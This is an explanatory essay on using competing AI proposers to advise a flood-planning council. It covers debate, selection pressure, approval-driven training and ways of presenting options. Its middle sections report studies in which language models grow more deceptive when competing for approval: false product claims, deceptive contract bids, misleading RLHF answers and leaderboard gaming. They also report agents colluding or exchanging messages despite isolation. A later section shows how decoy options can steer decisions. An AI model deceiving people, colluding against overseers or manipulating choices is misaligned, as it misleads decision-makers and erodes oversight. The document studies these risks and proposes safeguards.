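In all these experiments, the question had a right answer and one of the debaters was defending it. In a debate between the sea wall and the wetland, both plans may be sound, or both may rest on the outdated tide record. If both rest on that record, neither debater has a reason to point out the flaw. They also wouldn't gain by recommending the buyout. A council could assign another proposer to argue for waiting, or for a plan that nobody has submitted.

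Debate is most useful for claims that someone can check, such as the claim that the wall would avoid 80% of the damage. It can't settle whether the extra protection is worth the extra cost. Even a factual claim can be hard to refute if it depends on a long calculation. The wetland's proposer may be fairly sure that the wall's cost estimate contains a mistake but unable to say which of its 300 lines is wrong, and the judge can't tell that objection from a bluff. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate meant to prevent this, but they support it with mathematics rather than a trial with real plans.

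Letting one adviser choose which plan to recommend creates a different problem. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) studied an adviser to a decision-maker who knows less about the projects and can reject all of them. Even when the same project is best for both, the adviser may recommend another that looks better to the decision-maker, for fear that the best one would be rejected. An adviser who expects the council to distrust wetlands might recommend the wall despite knowing that the wetland would suit everyone better. Assigning a proposer to each plan removes this choice, since the wetland's proposer has to argue for the wetland.

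The council can still measure whether debate helps it. An engineer could plant errors in old plans, such as an undersized pump or a missing drain valve, and compare how often the council finds them after a debate with how often it finds them after hearing one adviser. Planted errors may be easier to find than proposers' own errors, so the difference between the two rates would be more informative than either rate alone.

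## What competing for approval does to proposers

A council's choices affect which proposers it will hear from next year, though the theory of competing advisers mostly takes the advisers' aims and habits as given. If the council keeps rejecting one proposer's plans, the operator will probably drop that proposer. If the council keeps choosing another's, the operator may run more copies of that proposer, reuse its prompt or train it further on the plans that won. Whatever made those plans win then becomes more common, whether or not it made the plans better.

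### How a trait spreads

Suppose 5% of proposers understate their costs, and this makes the council 10% more likely to choose their plans. If the operator copies proposers in proportion to their wins, the ratio of understaters to the rest grows by 10% each round. After 50 rounds, understaters make up about 86% of the pool, even if no proposer intends to deceive anyone.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) set up this kind of selection deliberately. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their standing instructions, answered an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Every answer earned 100 units of currency. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit per token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy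 of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors.

| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market because agents that showed less working paid less and also made more mistakes, though nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rule, so they could not have been scheming. A council that favours short, readable plans could similarly end up with proposers that do fewer checks.

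### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when the reward is an audience's approval. They used two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

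For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty people with different personas, who each commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model on the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

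GPT-4o checked the test messages for false or harmful content. These results are for text feedback, which on average won slightly more approval than rejection fine-tuning.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
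| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama, though not everyone would count that as a fault.

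The tradeoff is less tidy than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that gave Llama its 6.3-point gain raised its misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The summary also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in election disinformation. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, do belong together, but they come from Qwen. Llama's disinformation fell by 29% while its engagement rose.

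Percentage increases can also make small changes look large. Qwen's misleading sales pitches went from about 9 in 1,024 to 13, which could easily be chance. Its false social media posts went from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. El and Zou repeated the checks on the messages but not the training, so the results don't show how much training runs would vary. They also had no comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages, so part of the change may come from the extra training.

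Unlike real customers, the simulated audience couldn't look anything up or remember being misled. El and Zou did test one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The gain in approval therefore carried over to people, but the test didn't measure whether the descriptions misled them.

The closest thing to a replication is El and Zou's own second experiment, in which the simulated audience had ages, incomes and other demographic traits instead of biographies. Approval rose about as much as in the first experiment, or more. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Competing for approval often increased deception in these tests, but the size of the increase depended on the audience.

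*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied a contest closer to the council's. Agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios, and GPT-4o, playing the client, chose the winner without seeing the bidders' actual capabilities. After one session, each agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. GPT-5's win rate then rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. The agents were already deceptive before the revision, which strengthened that tendency. But when the researchers steered Gemini 2.5 Pro towards truthful strategies, it won every bid, although GPT-4o, which also audited the bids, still found many false claims in them.

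Models can also deceive competitors without any such revision. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), language models ran competing businesses and emailed each other. The main classifier labelled 12.6% of their 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims, although nothing in the design encouraged lying.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

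Developers have competed for real people's approval on Chatbot Arena since 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

In 2024 the site's operators estimated how much style affects the votes. They modelled the log-odds that one answer beats another as

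difference in skill + γ × difference in style,

where style covers length, headings, bold text and lists, each with its own γ. Longer answers won more votes, and length had a much larger effect than formatting. Adjusting for style lowered GPT-4o mini's rank and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and the operators later made the adjusted ranking the default. The adjustment covers only features that somebody thought to measure. It can also penalise an answer that is longer because it is more complete.

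In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation reached second place on the leaderboard. The public version later ranked about 32nd. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the month before that release. Developers could test several variants and publish only the best score, which rewards luck as well as quality. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The size of the advantage from testing many variants is less clear, because the paper reports a simulated gain of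 about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

Their training experiment is more direct evidence of what approval does to a model. As they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tasks improved little. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) likewise warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

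Singh and colleagues proposed that the site publish every score, cap the number of private variants, show models to voters more evenly, remove old models evenly and list the removals. The paper acknowledges that several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The operators replied that any developer could submit more models for testing, and that it is not unfair if some submit more than others. Publishing only a developer's best score inflates it even if everyone has the same access. A flood proposer could inflate its score in the same way by trying 27 drafts on a simulated council and submitting only the one the council liked most.

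### When wrong answers become more convincing

Many developers train models on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at the task or only better at convincing people. The study used one 7-billion-parameter model for questions about long passages and another for programming problems. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

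| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators tried. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the untrained model's but judged them less accurately.

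In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this evidence. They reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and they write that this has happened in real products. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and later said that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The incentive is real, but the figures in the table are poor evidence of its strength.

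### Understated costs and risks

Human promoters faced this pressure long before language models did. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Flyvbjerg and colleagues later found that rail passenger forecasts were, on average, about double the actual numbers.

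Cost estimates hadn't improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink with experience, and they concluded that promoters had understated costs to get projects approved. The figures alone can't prove this. Governments that choose the project with the lowest estimate will see overruns even if every estimate is honest, for the same reason that a winning plan tends to do worse than predicted. Critics such as Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui also object that many projects grow in scope after the first estimate. More direct evidence comes from Martin Wachs, who interviewed transport forecasters in the 1980s and reported that many had adjusted their figures to satisfy their superiors.

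Understating costs also distorts the comparison between plans. If the sea wall's proposer quoted 58 million instead of 90 million, the wall would seem to cost less and prevent more damage than both the buyout and the pumps. The council would then drop the buyout, which is a sound option at the true prices. The council could add the usual overrun for similar projects to every quote, as Flyvbjerg recommends. But this penalises proposers that quote honestly, and proposers that expect the addition can quote even less.

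### Plans that drift towards one approver

Competition can also remove the variety the council wanted. In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling showed why two shops on one street may both end up in the middle, and in 1957 Anthony Downs applied the idea to political parties competing for voters.

Suppose two proposers each submit a plan that divides the budget between a wall and a wetland, and the council will choose the plan closest to its preferred split. The proposers know only that the council's preferred share for the wetland is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If one proposes 25% and the other 75%, the nearer plan will differ from the council's preference by 12.5 points on average. But the first proposer can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 62.5% by proposing 50% instead. The second has the same incentive, so both propose 50%, and the average difference doubles to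 25 points.

Adding proposers increases variety less than it should. Four proposers can settle in two pairs, at 25% and 75%, so the council gets only two different plans. If the proposers think they know exactly what the council wants, they will all propose that, and a false rumour that councillors dislike wetlands could lead them all to leave wetlands out.

Selection also narrows the pool of proposers. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, an average of 6.7 of the 20 original agents still had descendants after 25 rounds. In the market that charged for tokens, about as many agents were replaced, but an average of only 1.3 original agents still had descendants. In eight of the ten runs, every remaining agent descended from the same original, so a council that hired several proposers from that pool would in effect be hiring one.

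### Coordination among proposers

Proposers might do better by cooperating at the council's expense than by trying to beat each other, for example by all padding their budgets and taking turns winning. A commenter on Drexler's open-agency essay objected that even a system of mostly well-behaved agents would be under great pressure to seek larger budgets.

Suppose padding is worth 1 to whichever of *n* proposers wins a round, and each wins equally often. A proposer that undercuts the others gains almost 1 immediately but nothing afterwards, because the others stop padding too. If it values each round at δ times the one before, continuing to pad is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − δ), so collusion lasts only if δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This minimum is 0.5 for two proposers and 0.9 for ten, so collusion is harder to sustain in larger groups.

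Proposers don't need to exchange messages to reach such an arrangement. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by observing which prices are profitable. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) cites similar findings for language models that repeatedly bid against each other in an auction.

Drexler's main reply to such worries was that a single defector can expose the others. A commenter defending his essay compared each proposer to a prisoner who is questioned separately and whose ten or twenty fellow prisoners are strangers from different backgrounds. The commenter added that people will stop using a model once they catch it deceiving. If each of ten proposers would keep a secret 90% of the time, all ten would keep it about 35% of the time if they decide independently, but 90% of the time if they are copies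 of one model that decide alike.

Drexler's other safeguard is to run each proposer as a fixed copy with no memory, so that it can't punish a rival for undercutting it earlier. Training over many rounds could still have the same effect as that punishment. Pilgrim's agents had no memory either, and selection still adapted them to their market. Isolating proposers can also fail in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages during a security test in July 2026.

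### Rewards that depend less on approval

The most direct remedy is Drexler's proposal to reward a proposer for its plan's results rather than its adoption. Wen and colleagues report that when they trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, although this is the study whose code is in dispute. But a sea wall's results are slow to appear and depend partly on the weather. The council also never learns how the rejected plans would have turned out, so a proposer that loses because it is honest gets no credit. Outcome-based penalties may also be less effective when competition is fiercest. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), adding seller warrants, a kind of guarantee, to a reputation system nearly eliminated deception when sellers faced rising fees or debt, but not during a price war.

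Forecasts can give earlier evidence. Each proposer could attach probabilities to events that the council can check within a year or two, such as whether construction will exceed its first-year budget. If a proposer states a probability *q*, and the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the council can give it a penalty of (*q* − *o*)², which is lowest on average when the proposer states what it believes. A proposer that believes the risk is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 if it says 30% and 0.25 if it says 10%. Understating the risk adds only 0.04 to its expected penalty, so a proposer will still do it if looking safer is worth more than that.

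The council can't score forecasts about plans it doesn't build, either. Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues showed in 2011 that forecasters then have a proper incentive to be honest only if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen and adjusts the scores for those chances. A council might accept leaving the decision partly to chance when choosing between two kinds of sandbag, but not when deciding on a 90-million wall.

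Requiring each plan to list its weaknesses takes less work, and models can often identify their own false claims. When Ying and colleagues asked agents to assess their own conduct, the agents admitted every deception that GPT-4o had found, unless the researchers had steered them towards deceptive strategies. In that case, Gemini and Qwen missed about 30%. But the agents didn't lose a contract by admitting deception. If the council marks plans down for serious weaknesses, selection will favour proposers that admit only trivial ones. The council could instead collect the lists separately and penalise a proposer for leaving out a weakness that someone else finds.

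One way to use competition against the approval problem is to reward proposers for exposing rivals' errors. Some theorems support this approach when rivals have opposed interests and the same evidence. Letting rivals challenge each other may not be enough. In the bidding contests, agents could question each other's claims over several turns, yet 80% to 92% of sessions still contained deception. The bidders had private information about their own abilities, so their rivals had little to check the claims against.

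Rewarding every objection would also encourage proposers to send the council weak ones. Suppose a proposer gains *r* for a confirmed error and loses *c* for a false alarm. It should then expect to gain from objecting only if its confidence is above *c*/(*r* + *c*). If the two amounts are equal, the threshold is 50%, so it will keep quiet about a fatal flaw that it thinks is 40% likely. If *r* is three times *c*, the threshold falls to 25%, but the council will have more false alarms to check. No reward of this kind will reveal an error that all the proposers share.

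Finally, the operator can keep the council's choices out of the training data and train proposers only on results that a program or an engineer has checked. This removes the most direct way for approval to change a model, but some qualities, such as whether residents would like living beside the plan, can be judged mainly by what people approve. Other kinds of selection also remain, since someone still decides which proposers to hire again and which prompts to reuse. A council that rents its models also can't control whether their developers trained them on other people's votes.

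## Showing options and tradeoffs to a decision-maker

The way options are presented affects which ones people approve. The flood council could receive its plans already ranked, or in a table that lets the council rank them itself. A ranking is quicker to read, but its formula can rule out a sound plan before the council has considered it.

### Why no weighting picks the buyout

A common way to rank plans is to subtract a weighted cost from the benefit. Let λ be the number of percentage points of flood protection that the council would give up to save 1 million. A plan's score is then

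percentage of damage avoided − λ × cost in millions.

| Plan | Cost (millions) | Damage avoided | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.7 | Score at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | 90 | 80% | 35 | 17 | −1 |
| Restored wetland | 40 | 45% | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| Buying out the lowest streets | 60 | 50% | 20 | 8 | −4 |
| Pumps | 70 | 40% | 5 | −9 | −23 |

The pumps cost more than the wetland and the buyout and avoid less damage than either, so they score below both at every weight. The buyout is non-dominated, but it never has the highest score. It costs 20 million more than the wetland and avoids 5 points more damage, so it beats the wetland only if λ is below 0.25. It costs 30 million less than the wall and avoids 30 points less damage, so it beats the wall only if λ is above 1. No weight meets both conditions. The buyout comes closest at λ = 0.7, where it is 9 points behind.

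On a graph of damage avoided against cost, a straight line from the wetland to the wall passes through 59% at a cost of 60 million. The buyout avoids 50% at that cost, which puts it below the line, where a weighted sum never selects a plan. But the point at 59% combines three-fifths of the wetland's figures with two-fifths of the wall's, so the weighted sum excludes the buyout because it is worse than a plan that nobody has proposed.

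The weighted sum is correct for a council that would always trade money for protection at the same rate, but many councils wouldn't. A budget limit, such as 70 million, or a minimum level of protection can make the buyout the best choice. For example, if the insurer requires the town to avoid half the damage, the buyout is the cheapest way to comply.

A different formula can select the buyout. Among the three non-dominated plans, the lowest cost is 40 million and the best protection is 80%. Suppose the council measures how far each plan falls short of these two figures, as a fraction of the range between best and worst. It then picks the plan whose larger shortfall is smallest. The wall has a shortfall of 1 on cost, and the wetland has a shortfall of 1 on protection. The buyout has shortfalls of 0.4 and 0.86, so it wins. The winner can depend on the formula as well as the weights, and a council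 that receives only a ranked list can't see which formula or weights were used.

### Reducing twenty drafts to a few

Suppose the proposers return twenty workable drafts. Somebody can shorten the list in these steps:

1. Set aside the dominated plans.
2. Group near-duplicates, using a distance measure or a plain list of what each plan would build.
3. Keep one plan from each group, and note how many drafts it represents.
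4. State the assumptions on which the remaining plans differ.
5. Add the option of doing nothing.

Setting aside dominated plans shortens the list a lot only if there are few criteria. If the plans' rankings on different criteria are unrelated, an average of 3.6 of the twenty are non-dominated on two criteria, 7.3 on three and 14.2 on five. The council should choose its criteria carefully, because each one it adds makes it easier for a mediocre plan to stay on the list. Leaving out a criterion is also risky. If the pumps could start work in one year and the other plans would take at least five, the pumps would no longer be dominated once speed was included as a criterion.

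The figures are also estimates. If the wetland avoided 38% of the damage instead of 45%, it wouldn't dominate the pumps, although the buyout still would. The dominated plans are therefore worth keeping on file. One of them may also become the best remaining choice if the owners of the lowest streets refuse to sell.

The final list might look like this, with invented assumptions.

| Option | Cost (millions) | Damage avoided | What has to be true |
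|---|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | 90 | 80% | The tide record is correct, and the storm drains get valves |
| Restored wetland | 40 | 45% | The marsh establishes itself within ten years |
| Buyout | 60 | 50% | Most owners agree to sell |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | The town can keep paying for repairs |

Doing nothing belongs on the list because it may be the best choice. It has a better weighted sum than even the wetland if λ is above 1.125.

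### Searching for different plans at nearly the same cost

Downey Brill, Shoou-Yuh Chang and Lewis Hopkins (1982) proposed a method for looking for plans that nobody has suggested, called modelling to generate alternatives, and illustrated it with land-use planning. They reasoned that a mathematical model always leaves out some things people care about, such as local opposition, so the plan people would like best may score slightly below the model's optimum.

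Their "hop, skip and jump" method first finds the cheapest plan *x*\*, with cost *f*(*x*\*). It then allows a little extra cost, such as ε = 10%, and searches for a plan that uses as little as possible of whatever the earlier plans used:

minimise the sum of *x*ⱼ over all components *j* in the earlier plans, subject to *f*(*x*) ≤ (1 + ε) *f*(*x*\*).

The method repeats this search, adding each new plan's components to the sum, until the plans stop changing much.

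Suppose the council wants to avoid half of the damage and the cheapest way is the 60-million buyout. The method would search for a plan that avoids as much damage for at most 66 million while buying as few houses as possible. It might find a larger wetland with a low wall behind it. If the plan with the fewest purchases still requires buying twenty houses, the council learns that every plan that meets its goal within that budget needs at least twenty purchases, assuming the model is right.

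Energy planners now use this approach widely. Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, call a decision that appears in every near-optimal plan a "must-have" and one that appears in none a "must-avoid". In their model of a fully renewable European electricity system, accepting just 0.5% more than the lowest cost allowed a wide range of investments. But every plan within 10% of the lowest cost needed wind power, onshore or offshore, as well as some hydrogen storage and a stronger grid. These results are more useful than a single cheapest design to a government facing protests against onshore wind farms, because they show that it could build offshore instead.

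A few alternatives may still miss something important. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) argues for studying the whole set of near-optimal plans. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) does this for imported fuels by finding the outer boundary of all designs within 10% of the lowest cost. Its model is convex, so any blend of two near-optimal designs is also workable and near-optimal. Assuming that plans can be blended this way is reasonable for megawatts of wind and solar power, but not for sea walls and wetlands.

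The near-optimal set also depends on the model's inputs. *G-ORACLE* (2026) describes studies looking for designs that stay near-optimal across different technology costs or historical weather years. The council could similarly check which plans still perform well if the tide record is wrong.

### How people choose from a list

Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper's (2000) jam experiment is the best-known evidence that long lists of options discourage people from choosing. About 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of 6 jams later bought one, compared with 3% at a display of 24. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments on choice overload in 2010, the average effect was close to zero, since more options hurt in some experiments and helped in others.

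In a 2015 meta-analysis of 99 results, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman found that choice overload was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they wanted to decide with little effort. Flood plans are complex, and the council may not know how it values the beach against the budget. The experiments mostly involved people choosing products for themselves, so they don't show whether a council should ask for four plans or seven. But they suggest that making the plans easier to compare may help more than removing one.

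The order of a list affects even experts' choices. Daniel Feenberg and colleagues (2017) studied a weekly email that lists new economics papers in an essentially random order. The paper at the top was about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and cited over the next two years. In California elections, where a lottery determines the order of names, Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) found that being listed first gained major-party candidates one to three percentage points in primaries but made no significant difference to them in general elections, where voters know the parties. Order therefore probably matters least when people already have firm preferences.

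People can also be swayed by an option they would never choose. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed in 1982 that adding a decoy that is worse than one alternative on every criterion, but worse than the other on only some, makes people more likely to choose the first. Later researchers had trouble reproducing this. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported in 2014 that only 11 of their 91 attempts produced a reliable effect. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in the same year that the effect mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products instead of reading numbers. A council usually reads numbers, so a decoy could still sway it.

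### Several AI answers, or arguments on both sides

An AI system that recommends one plan leaves the decision-maker to accept or reject it. Tim Miller proposes that AI instead offer evidence for and against the options people are considering and explain the tradeoffs between them. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) supports this approach, arguing that recommendations can lead people to rely on AI too much or too little.

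A good display helps people follow correct advice and override wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measures the two separately, which matters because a display can improve one and harm the other. Suppose an AI system is correct in 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and people follow it 90% of the time when it is correct and 60% when it is wrong. They make 80 correct decisions. If a new display makes them more sceptical and these rates fall to 80% and 40%, they make only 76. With a system that is correct 60% of the time, the same change would raise the number of correct decisions from 70 to 72.

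One-sided arguments seem to make people less discerning. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI prediction more when it came with an explanation. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and people's accuracy didn't meaningfully change. The most persuasive explanations also made them much slower.

Chenglei Si and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge whether factual claims were true. People who read a language model's explanation were about as accurate as those who read search results, and considerably faster, but they tended to believe the explanation when it was wrong. Showing arguments both for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance, although people still did no better than with search results. Thao Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) got a better result by showing the evidence for and against each possible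 answer. People were more accurate and over-relied on the AI less than when it gave a recommendation, but they rejected correct advice slightly more often.

Showing a second opinion has a similar drawback. Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin (2024) found that people who always saw one alongside the AI's recommendation followed wrong advice less often, but also followed right advice less often. Letting people decide when to ask for the second opinion sometimes avoided this drawback.

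Reliance on AI is difficult to measure when the advice comes from a panel of AI systems. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with 50 prediction tasks, counts people as relying on AI if they follow the panel's majority. By that measure, a council that chose a plan supported by only one of its four AI proposers would count as rejecting AI advice.

A panel can also put more pressure on people than a single adviser. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions on topics such as self-driving cars more than one agent did. Younger and less educated people were more susceptible. Ghosh and colleagues favour showing users several personas at once, but they warn that a uniform panel could increase conformity and that comparing many voices may tire people. They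 also note that researchers have mostly tested such systems with automated measures or expert ratings, so little is known about how people use them over time.

Nearly all of these experiments used short questions with a right answer. They support showing the council the case against each plan, but they don't establish whether the council would then choose better plans.

### AI-generated courses of action

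Military staffs often give a commander several "courses of action" to choose from. In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI tools for this kind of work in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming).

| Experiment | AI speed and output | People without AI | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | Baseline | No more mistakes than people made |
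| DASH 2 | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 3 options in about 16 minutes | Officially "on par" with people |
| DASH 3 | Plans in under a minute | About 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |

Accounts of the DASH 2 results differ on how well the AI tools performed. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the tools matched human accuracy. But in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that not all the plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. An officer who needed three minutes to check each of the ten AI-generated plans would need half an hour to check them all, longer than people took to write three plans.

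Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, which is more than any commander can compare. According to the Department of War, changing one algorithm would have raised the validity of a tool's recommendations from 70% to over 90%. At 70%, about 90 of every 300 options would be unusable.

The DASH 3 figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account. They compare the best of several tools with people's overall performance, so they are weak evidence of how a typical tool performs. The Air Force runs the programme and also judged the plans. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, cautioned that the organisers had deliberately put people under stress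 and given them unfamiliar problems, some outside their training. He added that the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could read it, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

The published figures cover the number of options, how quickly they were produced and whether they were viable, but not how much they differed. Ten viable versions of the same attack would give a commander little choice, even if they were produced quickly.

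In May 2026, the Air Force linked tools from different companies in a follow-up called MASH. One tool identified what could be done about a target, another ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third built a course of action around each of the top matches. A captain quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* said his team completed five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one. The Air Force was still analysing the data, so this is a user's impression rather than a measured result.

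The US Army's COA-GPT system generates and compares options. The Army Research Laboratory reports in *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) that the Army tried it in a large exercise in July 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) acknowledges that such systems can save time but warns against relying too much on their quantitative scores.

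Outside these trials, *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) tested something close to Drexler's division of roles. Five AI proposers with different specialities write plans, other agents attack them, and an adjudicator revises the best two before choosing. The study counts the non-dominated plans and measures their diversity across 50 scenarios. However, it scores plans with simple formulas that it describes as deliberately limited, so a high score doesn't show that a plan would work. *WARBENCH* (2026) found that nine models made worse decisions in cities. When their side was badly outmatched, the models often recommended withdrawing too early or making attacks that couldn't succeed.

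A fast first draft can also keep a team from considering other options. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a US Army War College wargame in July 2025 in which a team asked an AI system for a plan early on. The plan ignored resource limits, and the team took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one member defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that this is one anecdote, but it suggests that planners should sketch their own ideas before they read the AI's.

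### How the list can steer the choice

Whoever writes the list of options can influence the decision without stating anything false. Henry Kissinger joked that officials could get the current policy chosen by offering nuclear war and surrender as the only alternatives.

Suppose the official who writes the council's list wants the sea wall. The official could add a steel wall that costs 100 million and avoids 75% of the damage. The original wall beats the steel wall on both criteria, but the wetland and the buyout avoid less damage than it does, so the steel wall is a decoy for the original. The pumps could likewise be a decoy for the wetland and the buyout, since each of those beats the pumps on both criteria and the original wall doesn't.

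The official could also add a tidal barrier that costs 150 million and avoids 85% of the damage. Removing dominated plans wouldn't exclude the barrier, because no other plan dominates it, but its presence makes the wall look like a moderate choice. Itamar Simonson showed in 1989 that people often favour a middle option. Leaving out the buyout would also make the council more likely to choose the wall, if it finds the wetland's protection too weak.

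Adding an option can also change the result of a formula. The rule that minimised the larger shortfall selected the buyout from three plans. If the official adds the option of doing nothing, the lowest cost becomes zero and the ranges for both criteria get wider. The same rule then selects the wetland, although neither plan has changed. The council can prevent this by fixing the best and worst values for each criterion before it sees the list.

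In a chain of tools like the one in MASH, the list of options can narrow before any person sees it, even if nobody intends it to. If the tool that ranks the means puts one near the bottom, the next tool may never build a plan around it.

A dominated plan on a short list is the easiest warning sign to check for. If only one option dominates it, the council should ask who added it and why, and compare the remaining plans without it. The council can also show its members the options in different orders and have them rank the plans privately before they talk. A council of nine is too small to measure an order effect reliably, but a large difference in rankings between the orders would be a reason to look again.

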